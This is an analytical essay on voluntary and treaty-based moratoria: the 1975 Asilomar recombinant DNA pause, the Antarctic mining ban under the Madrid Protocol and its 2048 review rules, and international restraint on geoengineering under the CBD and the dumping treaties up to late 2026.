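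Several things made compliance easy. The field was small, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that this made a voluntary consensus easier to reach. The signatories were among its most eminent members, so a defector would have offended the people who judged grants and appointments. Academic biologists gain credit mainly by publishing, but publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach, and the journals that had carried the letter could have refused the paper. A government, by contrast, can benefit from a weapon while keeping it secret.

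Public funding also gave scientists a reason to comply, though more with the guidelines than with the pause. After 1976, the NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke its rules, but Grace points out that the original moratorium carried no comparable penalty. British scientists were under more pressure to observe the moratorium because one of their main funders had adopted it.

The pause was also short and narrow. Asilomar came seven months after the Berg letter, although Peterson dates the return to recombinant DNA experiments to mid-1976, when the guidelines appeared. Scientists knew from the start that the restrictions would soon be reconsidered at a meeting, and they could do much other work in the meantime.

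An incident at UCSF in 1977 shows that competition could weaken compliance even where a funder had the power to punish. Researchers there were racing a team at Harvard and others to copy the commercially valuable gene for insulin. According to Yi, a postdoctoral researcher used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently by mistake. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria into March, and later destroyed them. The case became public only after a rumour reached a journalist. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach concerned the later NIH guidelines, so it does not contradict the claim that scientists observed the pause.

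### How far the episode supports its reputation

Grace wrote the 2015 study to see what Asilomar could teach people worried about artificial intelligence, and found mixed results. The scientists stopped the listed experiments, agreed on safety rules and got most laboratories to follow them, as they had intended. They also taught safer habits to chemists and other newcomers who had little training in handling microbes. But they probably prevented no disaster, because recombinant DNA turned out to pose very little danger.

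People still dispute whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace in an interview that biologists were probably aware that altered microbes tend to be weak. But they did not yet know that bacteria take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, which makes artificial combinations less strange. Grace finds no strong evidence that disaster was close and no argument for safety that the scientists clearly should have accepted. Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions, so the later reassuring evidence does not prove that the pause was a mistake.

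It is also unclear whether the rules would have worked against a serious danger. Grace gives the example of a microbe that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve that rate. The precautions would halve the harm if the microbe caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. The weakened *E. coli* also proved hardier than its makers had believed.

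The scientists also never had to decide whether to stop a promising field for good, which would have been the hardest decision. Grace doubts that they would have stopped it on suspicion alone. Many wanted to resume their work, and several leading figures noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about everyone else's.

The option value of a pause depends on what people learn during it, and they learned little about the hazards during this one. According to the Asilomar statement, scientists still knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world. The seven months produced a plan for proceeding carefully, and the reassuring evidence came later, from research done under the guidelines. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for gradual progress under containment than for a long halt.

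### Scientists and the public

Critics object that the people who stood to gain from the research decided how dangerous it was. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained that the conference considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do, and overlooked commercial uses and misuse. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had warned about the social effects of genetic engineering, but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. They also declined to publish a dissenting working-group view at length. Krimsky suspected that they feared giving outsiders a reason to take over.

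Fear of outside regulation was certainly a strong motive. Berg and Baltimore have replied that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and Berg adds that the journalists kept it from looking like a secret deal. Keeping to scientific questions was reasonable for a three-and-a-half-day meeting, since microbiologists could settle how to contain a bacterium but had no special authority on eugenics. But that does not explain why the scientists should also have chosen which questions came first.

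The public gained more influence afterwards. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, insisted on public consultation against the wishes of some scientists. From 1979, a third of the NIH advisory committee's members were non-scientists. But by then the Asilomar statement had already defined the problem as one of laboratory safety. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's real legacy is this approach to scientific self-regulation, not its particular rules.

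### The Stanford patent

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the Berg letter. An official in its licensing office had read a newspaper article about the frog experiment and persuaded Cohen, who was hesitant, that the university should not leave the profits to private industry. The application named Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims, and Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mainly paid for.

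The application did not break the moratorium, which covered only experiments. But two people who had signed an appeal for restraint now stood to control the technique, and few people at Asilomar knew it. Berg had learned of the application shortly before the conference and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quick.

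Cohen replied that the university had started the process and that he would not profit personally. He added that Stanford would require companies licensing the technique to follow the NIH guidelines, which would extend them to firms without public funding. Yi is sceptical, and the breach at UCSF, Boyer's university, supports that view. In any case, safety was not the reason Stanford had applied.

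The patent showed that the pause had stopped some experiments but not competition between scientists, so those whose work was unaffected could still gain an advantage. Neither Mertz nor Morrow was legally recognized as an inventor.

### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited young researchers, social scientists, activists and people from China and the global South. The agenda included biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had excluded. It also covered "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Living things might have no defence against them.

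The broader membership made agreement harder. The participants in 1975 had one question to settle and could vote on it, but those in 2025 could not agree on one position for each theme. They instead published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of about a tenth of those attending. They did not discuss human genetic engineering, which scientists had debated at separate summits.

Some people looking back doubted that the pause could be repeated. One interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that scientists should not decide such matters alone, and that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that another Asilomar is hard to imagine. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests then make it very difficult to restrict. The biologists of 1974 acted just in time by that standard. Boyer co-founded Genentech, a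 company built on the new technique, in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared.

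## The ban on mining in Antarctica, 1981 to 2026

In October 1991 the states that govern Antarctica banned mining there, three years after finishing a convention that would have allowed it. No company had found a deposit worth extracting, so the states acted before any large commercial interest had formed. The ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048.

### From silence to voluntary restraint

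The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 does not mention minerals. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, part of a 1989 study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), explains that nobody urgently needed rules on mining and that the negotiators knew a more comprehensive treaty would be harder to agree on. Minerals would also have reopened the dispute over territory, since the state that owns land normally decides who may mine it and collects the royalties.

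In 1969 member governments received at least three inquiries from companies that wanted to prospect. Any answer risked a dispute over sovereignty. If Australia had licensed a survey in its sector under its own mining law, it would have been exercising sovereignty that Washington and Moscow did not accept. If the United States had licensed the same survey, Australia would have objected. The treaty's freeze on claims prevented conflict between them but gave nobody the authority to issue a permit. The State Department did not grant a Texas company's 1975 application to prospect in the Ross and Weddell Seas.

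Interest in Antarctic mining grew after the oil price rose in 1973. A research ship found traces of gas near Antarctica, and newspapers printed an official American estimate of the continent's oil that was based on almost no data. In 1976 the consultative parties, the states with a vote under the treaty, informally agreed to hold off exploration and mining. The following year they formally recommended voluntary restraint as long as they were making progress towards agreed rules. Governments expected this moratorium to end in regulated mining.

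The treaty's members decided in 1981 to negotiate rules for mining "as a matter of urgency". According to the OTA chapter, they thought agreement was much more likely before anyone made a major discovery. While nobody knew where the oil was, no government could tell whether a given rule would make it richer or poorer. The members also feared that, without rules, a company might find valuable minerals and start mining under one country's law. Malaysia added to the pressure by arguing at the United Nations that Antarctica did not belong to the colonial powers claiming it. The members wanted to settle the matter before the General Assembly tried to.

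Some environmentalists objected that even strict rules would encourage mining by removing the legal uncertainty that deterred investors. At the time, few governments would consider a complete ban.

### The convention of 1988

Thirty-three states concluded the minerals convention in Wellington on 2 June 1988, after six years of talks, according to *Death of a Treaty*, a law journal article on its collapse. The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) divided mining into three stages:

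- **Prospecting** meant surveys and small samples, with drilling no deeper than 25 metres unless members agreed otherwise.
- **Exploration** meant drilling and digging to measure a particular deposit.
- **Development** meant extracting it.

Exploration and development would each have required an approved management scheme. No mineral activity could have begun until members had judged that it would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife populations or the climate, and that operators could work safely and deal with accidents. Operators would also have been strictly liable for environmental damage, whether or not they had been careless.

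The convention contained several vetoes. The most important decisions, including whether to open an area to exploration, would have required consensus, so any one member could have kept an area closed. Nobody could apply for an exploration permit until a separate agreement on liability was in force, and members had to adopt that by consensus too. The convention might therefore have worked in practice as a moratorium for years. Each of the seven states with territorial claims could also prevent the convention from taking effect by refusing to join, and it failed because of this veto.

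### Why Australia and France refused

In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel. Two months later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. Both accidents helped the environmental groups and their famous ally, the French oceanographer Jacques Cousteau, in their campaign against the convention. In May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign it, and France also opposed it. The two governments proposed making Antarctica a nature reserve instead.

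Australia had economic as well as environmental motives. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, had objected that the country might lose control of the minerals in the sector it claimed, and the income from them. A ban would at least keep anyone else from profiting there.

Other governments had worked on the convention for six years, and some were angry, but their position was weak because blocking the rules left Antarctica closed. Under the restraint of 1977, nobody mined unless everybody agreed on rules. A government that wanted mining could have abandoned the restraint, but it would have endangered the whole treaty for very little gain. OTA's *Polar Prospects*, the full 1989 study, recommended ratifying the convention but predicted no oil field or mine in Antarctica for about three decades, "if ever". Only a deposit of world-class size and quality would have been profitable to mine.

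The United States held out longest among the large powers. A spring 1991 draft would have required unanimity to lift the ban even after 50 years, and the George H. W. Bush administration would not sign until negotiators added a way to withdraw. Negotiators adopted the final text in Madrid on 4 October 1991. It took effect on 14 January 1998, after all 26 states that had a vote in 1991 had ratified it.

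### What the Madrid Protocol says

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, states in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 24 forbids reservations, so no state can join and exempt itself from the ban.

The protocol relies on the right of inspection in the 1959 treaty to verify compliance, and extends it to the records that stations and ships must keep. A working mine or oil platform would be hard to hide from a visiting observer or a satellite.

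The rules on disputes are stricter than those in the 1959 treaty. If two states have a dispute over Article 7 and cannot agree within 12 months on how to settle it, either can take the other to arbitration without its consent, or to the International Court of Justice if both have accepted the Court. No tribunal may rule on the territorial claims.

### How the parties could lift the ban

Article 25 sets out two routes.

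| | At any time | At a review conference after January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopting a change** | Every consultative party agrees | A majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991 |
| **Bringing it into force** | Every consultative party ratifies | Three-quarters of the consultative parties ratify, including all 26 |
| **Rules for mining** | A binding regime must be in force | The change must include a binding regime |
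| **Leaving the protocol** | No right to withdraw | Any party may withdraw if the change to Article 7 is not in force three years after its adoption |

The left-hand column shows the only route open before 2048. The British government's notes to the *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013) stress that even unanimous agreement would not lift the ban until a binding legal regime for mining is in force. That regime must include an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable, and protect the interests of both the states that claim territory and those that don't. In effect, the parties would have to negotiate another convention like the one of 1988.

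From 14 January 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, any consultative party can demand a review conference. The conference could adopt a change with the support of most of the protocol's parties, including at least 20 of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. But all 26 would still have to ratify it, so each of them keeps a veto. Only states that gained a vote after 1991 lose theirs, and in 2025 these were Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must also ratify, but this would make no difference unless their number grew from 29 to at least 35, because 26 is more than three-quarters of any smaller number.

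The right to withdraw weakens those vetoes. If a conference adopted a mining regime at the start of 2048 and Australia refused to ratify it, the regime could not take effect. But from early 2051 any party could give notice of withdrawal, effective two years later, so a state that wanted to mine could be free of the protocol in 2053. No state could trigger this right alone, because at least 20 of the original states must first have approved a complete set of mining rules. The 1959 treaty, including its freeze on claims, would still bind a state that left the protocol, so the question of who may issue a mining permit would return.

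The ban has no expiry date and will continue after 2048 if no government asks for a conference. The belief that it ends that year resembles an earlier mistaken belief that the Antarctic Treaty would run out in 1991. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) reports that the treaty's members discussed the misconception at their 2016 meeting in Chile and passed a resolution promising to keep the ban. They repeated the promise in Helsinki in 2023. *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, from Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet that has investigated the subject for years, points out that the Helsinki declaration is non-binding and that the ban is "not immune to pressure".

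### Banning an industry that did not exist

The parties gave up profits that were uncertain and far off. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a dollar of profit due in 30 years is worth about 23 cents today, and one due in 50 years about 9 cents. No government had miners in Antarctica to compensate or tax revenue to replace. In 1981, officials had justified rules for mining by arguing that it was better to agree before anyone found oil, and that argument applied equally well to a ban.

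The ban was possible because the parties gave up little by accepting it, but they would also have given up little under the convention. They probably chose the ban because of the moratorium they had agreed to observe during negotiations. If companies had been free to explore until governments agreed on rules, Australia's refusal to join the convention would have left the continent open, and supporters of mining could have waited. Under the moratorium, the continent stayed closed until there were rules, so the advantage went to whoever was content without an agreement.

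The exit rules also helped. A mine or a large oil spill could damage the landscape for a very long time, since oil breaks down slowly in the cold, whereas a ban leaves the minerals in the ground, where later generations can still decide to mine them. The Bush administration wanted to keep that option open, and it could sign because the agreement had a withdrawal clause.

No state is known to have mined in Antarctica since 1991, but none is known to have found anything there worth mining, so it is hard to tell whether the ban would restrain a state with much to gain from breaking it.

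### Surveys, krill and the consensus rule

The exception for scientific research is the easiest part of the ban to abuse, because a ship mapping the seabed for geologists uses much the same equipment as one looking for oil. According to Daily Maverick (2024), campaigners in Cape Town protested in January 2023 against the arrival of a Russian polar survey ship, the *Akademik Karpinsky*. Its operator belongs to the state geological company Rosgeo, which had spoken in 2020 of some 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas under Antarctic waters. Russia describes the surveys as research. One way to test that description is to see whether the data become public, because the 1959 treaty requires scientists to share their results, while a prospector would want to keep them secret. Even a survey intended to find oil is a long way from drilling, but it could make Russia keener on a review conference in 2048.

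The clearest signs of strain are in marine conservation. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), manages fishing around the continent under a 1980 convention. It has 27 members, including Russia, China, the United States and the European Union, and decides by consensus. In 2009 it promised a network of marine protected areas across the Southern Ocean. It has created two, the second in the Ross Sea in 2016.

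The October 2025 meeting was particularly tense, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Some members wanted new protected areas, especially one around the Antarctic Peninsula that Argentina and Chile had first proposed in 2017. Others were more interested in increasing the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. Russia and China repeated their objections to new reserves. Members still agreed on smaller matters, renewing dozens of existing measures and, according to ICAS's *The Antarctic Deadlock*, agreeing to keep a public list of all vessels operating in the area.

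Krill boats may take 620,000 tonnes a year from the waters around the peninsula and the nearby islands. A rule that divided this catch among several zones expired in 2024 because members could not agree to renew it. WWF criticised the result in *Antarctic conservation takes a backward step*, since the fleet could now take far more of its catch where whales and penguins feed. The overall limit still held in 2025 and 2026. A record catch ended the 2025 season early, as Tomassoni (2025) reported in *Record Krill Catch Prompts Early End to Fishing Season in Antarctica*. In 2026 the fleet reached the limit on 12 August and had to stop, more than three months before the end of the season (Walters (2026), in *The krill crisis*).

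Two more weeks of talks in Hobart, Australia, ended on 30 October 2026 without new protected areas or new krill rules. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, counts this as the tenth failure in a row, although Argentina and Chile won support from Brazil and Uruguay for their plan. China surprised some observers by proposing its own protected area in the Cosmonauts Sea. Walters (2026), in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, is suspicious of the proposal. China and Russia have blocked most such proposals for about 15 years, and China is also trying to write its own model of protection into the commission's rules.

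Antarctica2030, a campaign for new reserves, is more hopeful. In a statement published by Eco News as *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), it says that important members agreed to hold an extra meeting on the peninsula and krill before the commission meets again in 2027. Campaigners have reason to keep spirits up, and talks have failed for a decade, so their optimism may be overstated. But a Chinese proposal at least gives the other members something to negotiate over.

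The unanimity rule that lets Russia and China block new marine reserves also protects the mining ban. Before 2048, neither country could lift the ban without the consent of Australia, France and every other consultative party. The ban also needs no renewal, unlike the krill rule that lapsed in 2024.

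## Geoengineering and the Convention on Biological Diversity, 1977 to 2026

In 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union backed the Environmental Modification Convention, which bans using the environment as a weapon but does not restrict peaceful modification. It therefore does not stop geoengineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate system to counter warming. The closest thing to a worldwide limit on geoengineering is a 2010 decision by the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). The decision is non-binding, the United States does not belong to the convention, and people still argue over whether the decision is a moratorium.

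### The treaty against weather warfare

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply routes, mostly in Laos, to try to wash out the roads with heavier rain. After newspapers exposed the programme, the US Senate passed a resolution in 1973 calling for a treaty. When Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in the summer of 1974, they agreed to hold talks. A year later their governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978.

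Members promise not to make hostile use of environmental modification against one another if its effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded that "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant harm to people, natural resources or the economy. Any one of the three is enough for a breach. Mexico and other critics complained that the thresholds left room for smaller attacks. An afternoon of cloud seeding over an enemy road, for example, might well fall below all of them.

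The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can ask for a committee of experts or complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, but no state is known to have done either. The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up little by agreeing to it. Nobody had shown that cloud seeding did much to slow the North Vietnamese, and neither superpower had a more powerful technique ready.

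Whether geoengineering breaks the 1977 treaty depends on its purpose. If a government cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and its neighbour's monsoon failed as a result, the damage could easily be widespread, long-lasting and severe. But the government would not have broken the treaty unless it meant to harm its neighbour.

### What is hard to undo

Ocean fertilisation means adding a nutrient, usually iron, to parts of the sea where its scarcity limits the growth of microscopic algae. The algae take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. The bloom fades within weeks, but nobody can recover the iron or the sunken material. The rotting algae use up oxygen in deep water, which may not return to the surface for centuries. The algae also consume other nutrients that currents would have carried to distant fisheries.

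Companies and researchers have proposed several other ways to store carbon in the sea, including adding alkaline minerals so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide, and sinking seaweed or other plant matter. With all of these methods, it is difficult to establish how much carbon stays in the sea. *Geoengineering*, a chapter in the United Nations' World Ocean Assessment, describes better measurement as the key to finding out whether they work.

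Solar radiation modification cools the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight away from it. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes do the same thing, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

Droplets sprayed into the stratosphere fall out within a couple of years, so spraying is physically one of the most reversible steps in this subject. But the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. Suppose greenhouse gases would have warmed the planet by 3°C and a spraying programme holds the warming to 2°C. If the programme stopped suddenly, most of the avoided degree of warming could occur within ten or twenty years. The planet is now warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so a full degree in ten years would be about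 four times as fast, and farmers, forests and wildlife would have much less time to adjust. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

A government could avoid the shock by winding the programme down over several decades, and other governments could keep spare aircraft ready to take over if one country stopped. These measures would work well in a strike or a change of government, but less well in a major war, which might stop everyone's aircraft at once. If emissions continue while the spraying hides their effect, the degree in the example grows to two, and stopping becomes more dangerous every year.

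### The 2008 decisions on ocean fertilisation

The first international limits on ocean fertilisation followed a 2007 plan by Planktos, an American firm, to release iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell credits for the carbon it expected to sink. In May 2008 the members of the CBD, meeting in Bonn, asked governments to ensure that ocean fertilisation did not take place until it had an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. They exempted small studies in coastal waters, which was an odd choice because the waters short of iron are mostly far out at sea. They also ruled out selling carbon credits from the research.

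That October, the members of two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, adopted their own resolution. According to the International Maritime Organization's *Marine geoengineering*, they decided that only "legitimate scientific research" should be allowed. This mattered because the United States is a party to the London Convention, though not to the Protocol.

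A German-Indian expedition tested the research exception almost immediately. In January 2009 its ship was on the way to fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean with iron when the German research ministry suspended the experiment, because the environment ministry thought it broke the Bonn decision. The research ministry let it go ahead after a review of the risks. The algae grew, but small crustaceans ate much of the bloom and little carbon sank. This result, which could not have been learned without the experiment, made ocean fertilisation look less promising, at least in those waters.

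In July 2012 a company working for a Haida village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific, hoping to revive the salmon catch and sell carbon credits. The release was far larger than any of the scientific experiments. Canada belonged to all three agreements, but its environment ministry investigated only after the release.

The members of the London Protocol responded in 2013 with an amendment that would make the limits on ocean fertilisation legally binding and let them add other techniques later. It takes effect only after two-thirds of the members have accepted it. In October 2024 the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering (2024), which drafts texts for the two dumping treaties, was still urging members to accept it.

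### Decision X/33, paragraph 8(w)

The CBD's members extended their restraint to almost all geoengineering at their tenth conference, in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010. The provision is one sub-paragraph in a long decision on biodiversity and climate change. The wording in the table comes from the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*.

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Invites Parties and other Governments" to "consider the guidance below" | Makes everything that follows advice, and addresses it to non-members too |
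| "according to national circumstances and priorities" | Lets each government adapt the advice |
| "in the absence of" global and effective regulation | Limits the halt to the period before such regulation exists |
| "no climate-related geo-engineering activities" that "may affect biodiversity" | Covers possible harm as well as proven harm, but not computer modelling or work indoors |
| "until there is an adequate scientific basis" and "appropriate consideration of the associated risks" | Sets the conditions for ending the halt; the risks include social, economic and cultural ones |
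| "small scale scientific research studies" in "a controlled setting" | Exempts research that needs specific data and has passed a thorough assessment beforehand |

The halt has no end date and lasts until its conditions are met, but nobody is assigned to decide when that happens. The conference could declare the science adequate, though a single member could block the declaration because the conference works by consensus. A government that wanted to go ahead could also declare the science adequate by itself, since the paragraph doesn't forbid it.

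The conditions are also looser than those of the 2008 Bonn decision, which required both an adequate scientific basis and a system of control before anyone could fertilise the ocean. The 2010 paragraph gives the lack of regulation as the reason for the halt, but the word "until" applies only to the science and the risks. On a strict reading, a government with good enough science could proceed even if there were still no global rules. The negotiators probably did not intend this, since they wrote that the paragraph should be consistent with the Bonn decision.

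The research exception replaced the reference to coastal waters with the undefined phrase "controlled setting". It also refers to Article 3 of the convention, under which states may exploit their own resources but must not damage the environment of other states. A study whose effects crossed a border would therefore be hard to justify.

SCoPEx, a Harvard University project, shows how uncertain the paragraph's limits are. Its scientists wanted to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. The open stratosphere is hardly a controlled setting, which counts against the experiment. But so little dust could not plausibly affect any plant or animal, so the paragraph may not have applied. By the same reasoning, it would not apply to a company that released a little sulphur for profit.

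A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or increases carbon uptake on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. It excludes capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. Taken literally, the definition might include planting a very large forest. It also groups technologies that cool the planet with those that remove carbon. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, argues that this grouping is misleading because the risks differ and carbon removal is much closer to large-scale use. Two years after the footnote, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity listed several definitions without choosing one.

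### Reaffirmed three times

The members adopted that second decision, XI/20, at their 2012 conference in Hyderabad. They reaffirmed paragraph 8(w) and noted that no single technique met "basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability". They thought regulation was most necessary for activities that could harm other countries or took place on the high seas or in the atmosphere, but recorded that they had no common view on which international body should regulate them.

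The convention's members invited governments to report what they had done to carry out the 2010 paragraph. These voluntary reports were the only means of checking compliance that the members had set up. The secretariat requested them in November 2013 and again in February 2015. The 2016 decision from Cancún, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*, notes that "very few Parties responded", so nobody could say, six years on, which countries had turned the guidance into law. Most governments had no geoengineering to stop, so their silence does not prove that they ignored the guidance.

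In the Cancún decision, the members also called for more research across disciplines. They recalled that the precautionary approach and general international law might apply to geoengineering but would be "an incomplete basis for global regulation".

Agreement on climate became harder after that. According to the Third World Network (TWN), which follows the talks for developing countries, the members failed to settle their climate text in 2022, and a preparatory meeting in 2023 put a whole draft in brackets, usually a sign that nobody has accepted the wording. They agreed on a text in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. The convention had 196 parties by then (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *2024 United Nations Biodiversity Conference*, 2024).

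The Cali text, decision 16/22, reaffirmed the earlier decisions. It also "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments, to ensure their implementation", which is stronger than inviting them to do so. The ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, welcomed the change in *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024). The members again asked governments to report on what they had done, twelve years after the first such request.

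Pacific island states, led by Fiji, proposed a warning about "serious and irreversible impacts on biodiversity" and about uncontrolled field experiments. Negotiators accepted it in a smaller group but removed it in the final session after Saudi Arabia objected. ETC Group attributes the objection to Saudi Arabia's interest in selling oil for longer, which is an opponent's account of its motives, though a plausible one. Under the consensus rule, one government could remove the reason for the restraint, but the restraint itself stayed in the text because nobody objected to it.

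### Is it a moratorium?

Campaigners usually call paragraph 8(w) a "de facto moratorium". Their best argument is that, under the paragraph, governments are to ensure that no geoengineering activities take place until certain conditions are met, which is what a moratorium is. Nearly all the world's governments adopted it by consensus and have repeated it ever since. ETC Group adds in *Protect coastal and marine biodiversity from geoengineering* that none of the conditions for lifting the moratorium has been met.

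The case against rests on the paragraph's opening verb, "invites", which governs everything after it. The paragraph invites governments to "consider" guidance in the light of their own priorities. Campaigners tend to start quoting after these words. The drafting group for the dumping treaties was more careful, and quoted the paragraph as one that "invites" governments to "ensure" restraint. Carbon Brief's *COP15*, an account of the 2022 conference, states that the convention's decisions are not legally binding. ETC Group (2024) itself distinguished between two of the decisions in a briefing on marine geoengineering, writing that the members had established a de facto moratorium on ocean fertilisation in 2008 but had "called for" no deployment of other techniques in 2010.

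A more ambitious legal argument uses the decision to interpret the convention's binding duties. Article 14 requires members to assess projects that may seriously harm biodiversity, as far as possible and as appropriate. If all the members have agreed on what caution means for geoengineering, a court might interpret Article 14 accordingly. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, when it held that conference decisions can sometimes count as agreed interpretations of a treaty. HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition opposed to geoengineering, cites the same opinion to argue that states must take their other environmental treaties into account when they act on climate.

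This argument can support a stricter reading of a binding duty to assess risks, but it cannot easily establish a ban. Agreement to "consider" guidance is weak evidence that governments meant to interpret anything. The members also remarked that the basis for regulation was incomplete, which suggests they had not already forbidden the activity.

Paragraph 8(w) is a moratorium in content but legally only a recommendation. If a member began a large spraying programme, others could accuse it of breaking its word, but they could not take it to court for breaching decision X/33 alone.

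The convention's decisions on geoengineering have even less authority over the United States, which signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it. Nearly every other country has joined, as the journalist Mike Shanahan notes. In these decisions the United States is one of the "other Governments", with no vote on the text and no obligation to report. The members include China, Russia, Iran and the European Union's states, so the decisions have the consent of many governments that distrust each other, but not of the United States, which may be the country most able to carry out geoengineering alone.

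### The Yerevan conference, October 2026

The next full conference ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. The final session lasted nearly twelve hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), but governments approved all the major texts, unlike in Cali, where the talks had run out of time. Most of the argument was about money. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official account, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), counts nearly 50 decisions, including one on marine and coastal biodiversity, but does not mention geoengineering. Delegates had prepared a recommendation for the marine and coastal decision in Nairobi that summer, according to Nyingi and Kantai's *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body* (2026).

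Preparations for the climate decision covered geoengineering. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Non-paper on item 5* (2025), a draft from October, urged members to "take into account" the earlier decisions. This is a softer request than the one made in Cali, because a government can take a decision into account without following it.

The 2010 paragraph did not depend on the outcome in Yerevan, because it needs no renewal and stays in place unless the members replace it. Eight days after the conference, HOME Alliance called on governments to uphold the "long-standing and repeatedly reaffirmed" moratorium, so the moratorium's most committed supporters evidently thought it had survived.

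Their attention had moved to the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey. In a statement for that meeting, HOME Alliance (2026) asked governments to keep credits for removing carbon at sea out of the Paris Agreement's carbon markets. In 2008 the members had forbidden selling credits from ocean fertilisation research. A large carbon market would give companies a lasting financial reason to want such sales allowed.

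### What has happened outside the conference halls

Several experiments have stopped since 2024, though not because of the CBD. Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024. In 2021 its organisers had cancelled a balloon test flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Europe. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington researchers from spraying sea salt off an old aircraft carrier to study how to brighten clouds. The city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health, but residents had learned of the experiment only after it began.

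Other work has gone ahead. In May 2025 ARIA, a British government agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. Britain, a party to the CBD, can cite the research exception. That August, American scientists with a federal permit released about 65,000 litres of sodium hydroxide into the Gulf of Maine to test whether more alkaline water would absorb more carbon dioxide.

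The scheme is harder to apply to private companies. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. It first did so in Mexico in 2022, without permission, and in January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments. The quantities are far too small to have a cooling effect. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is more serious. It raised $60 million from investors in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, which it hopes to sell to governments. A company with a patented particle and shareholders who want quick returns has a strong interest in ending any moratorium.

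The firmest prohibitions have come from states in the US, which never joined the convention. Unlike paragraph 8(w), these state laws are enforceable. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows fines of up to $100,000. Many supporters of these laws believed that aircraft were already secretly spraying the population, so the bans are poor evidence of considered caution about the climate.

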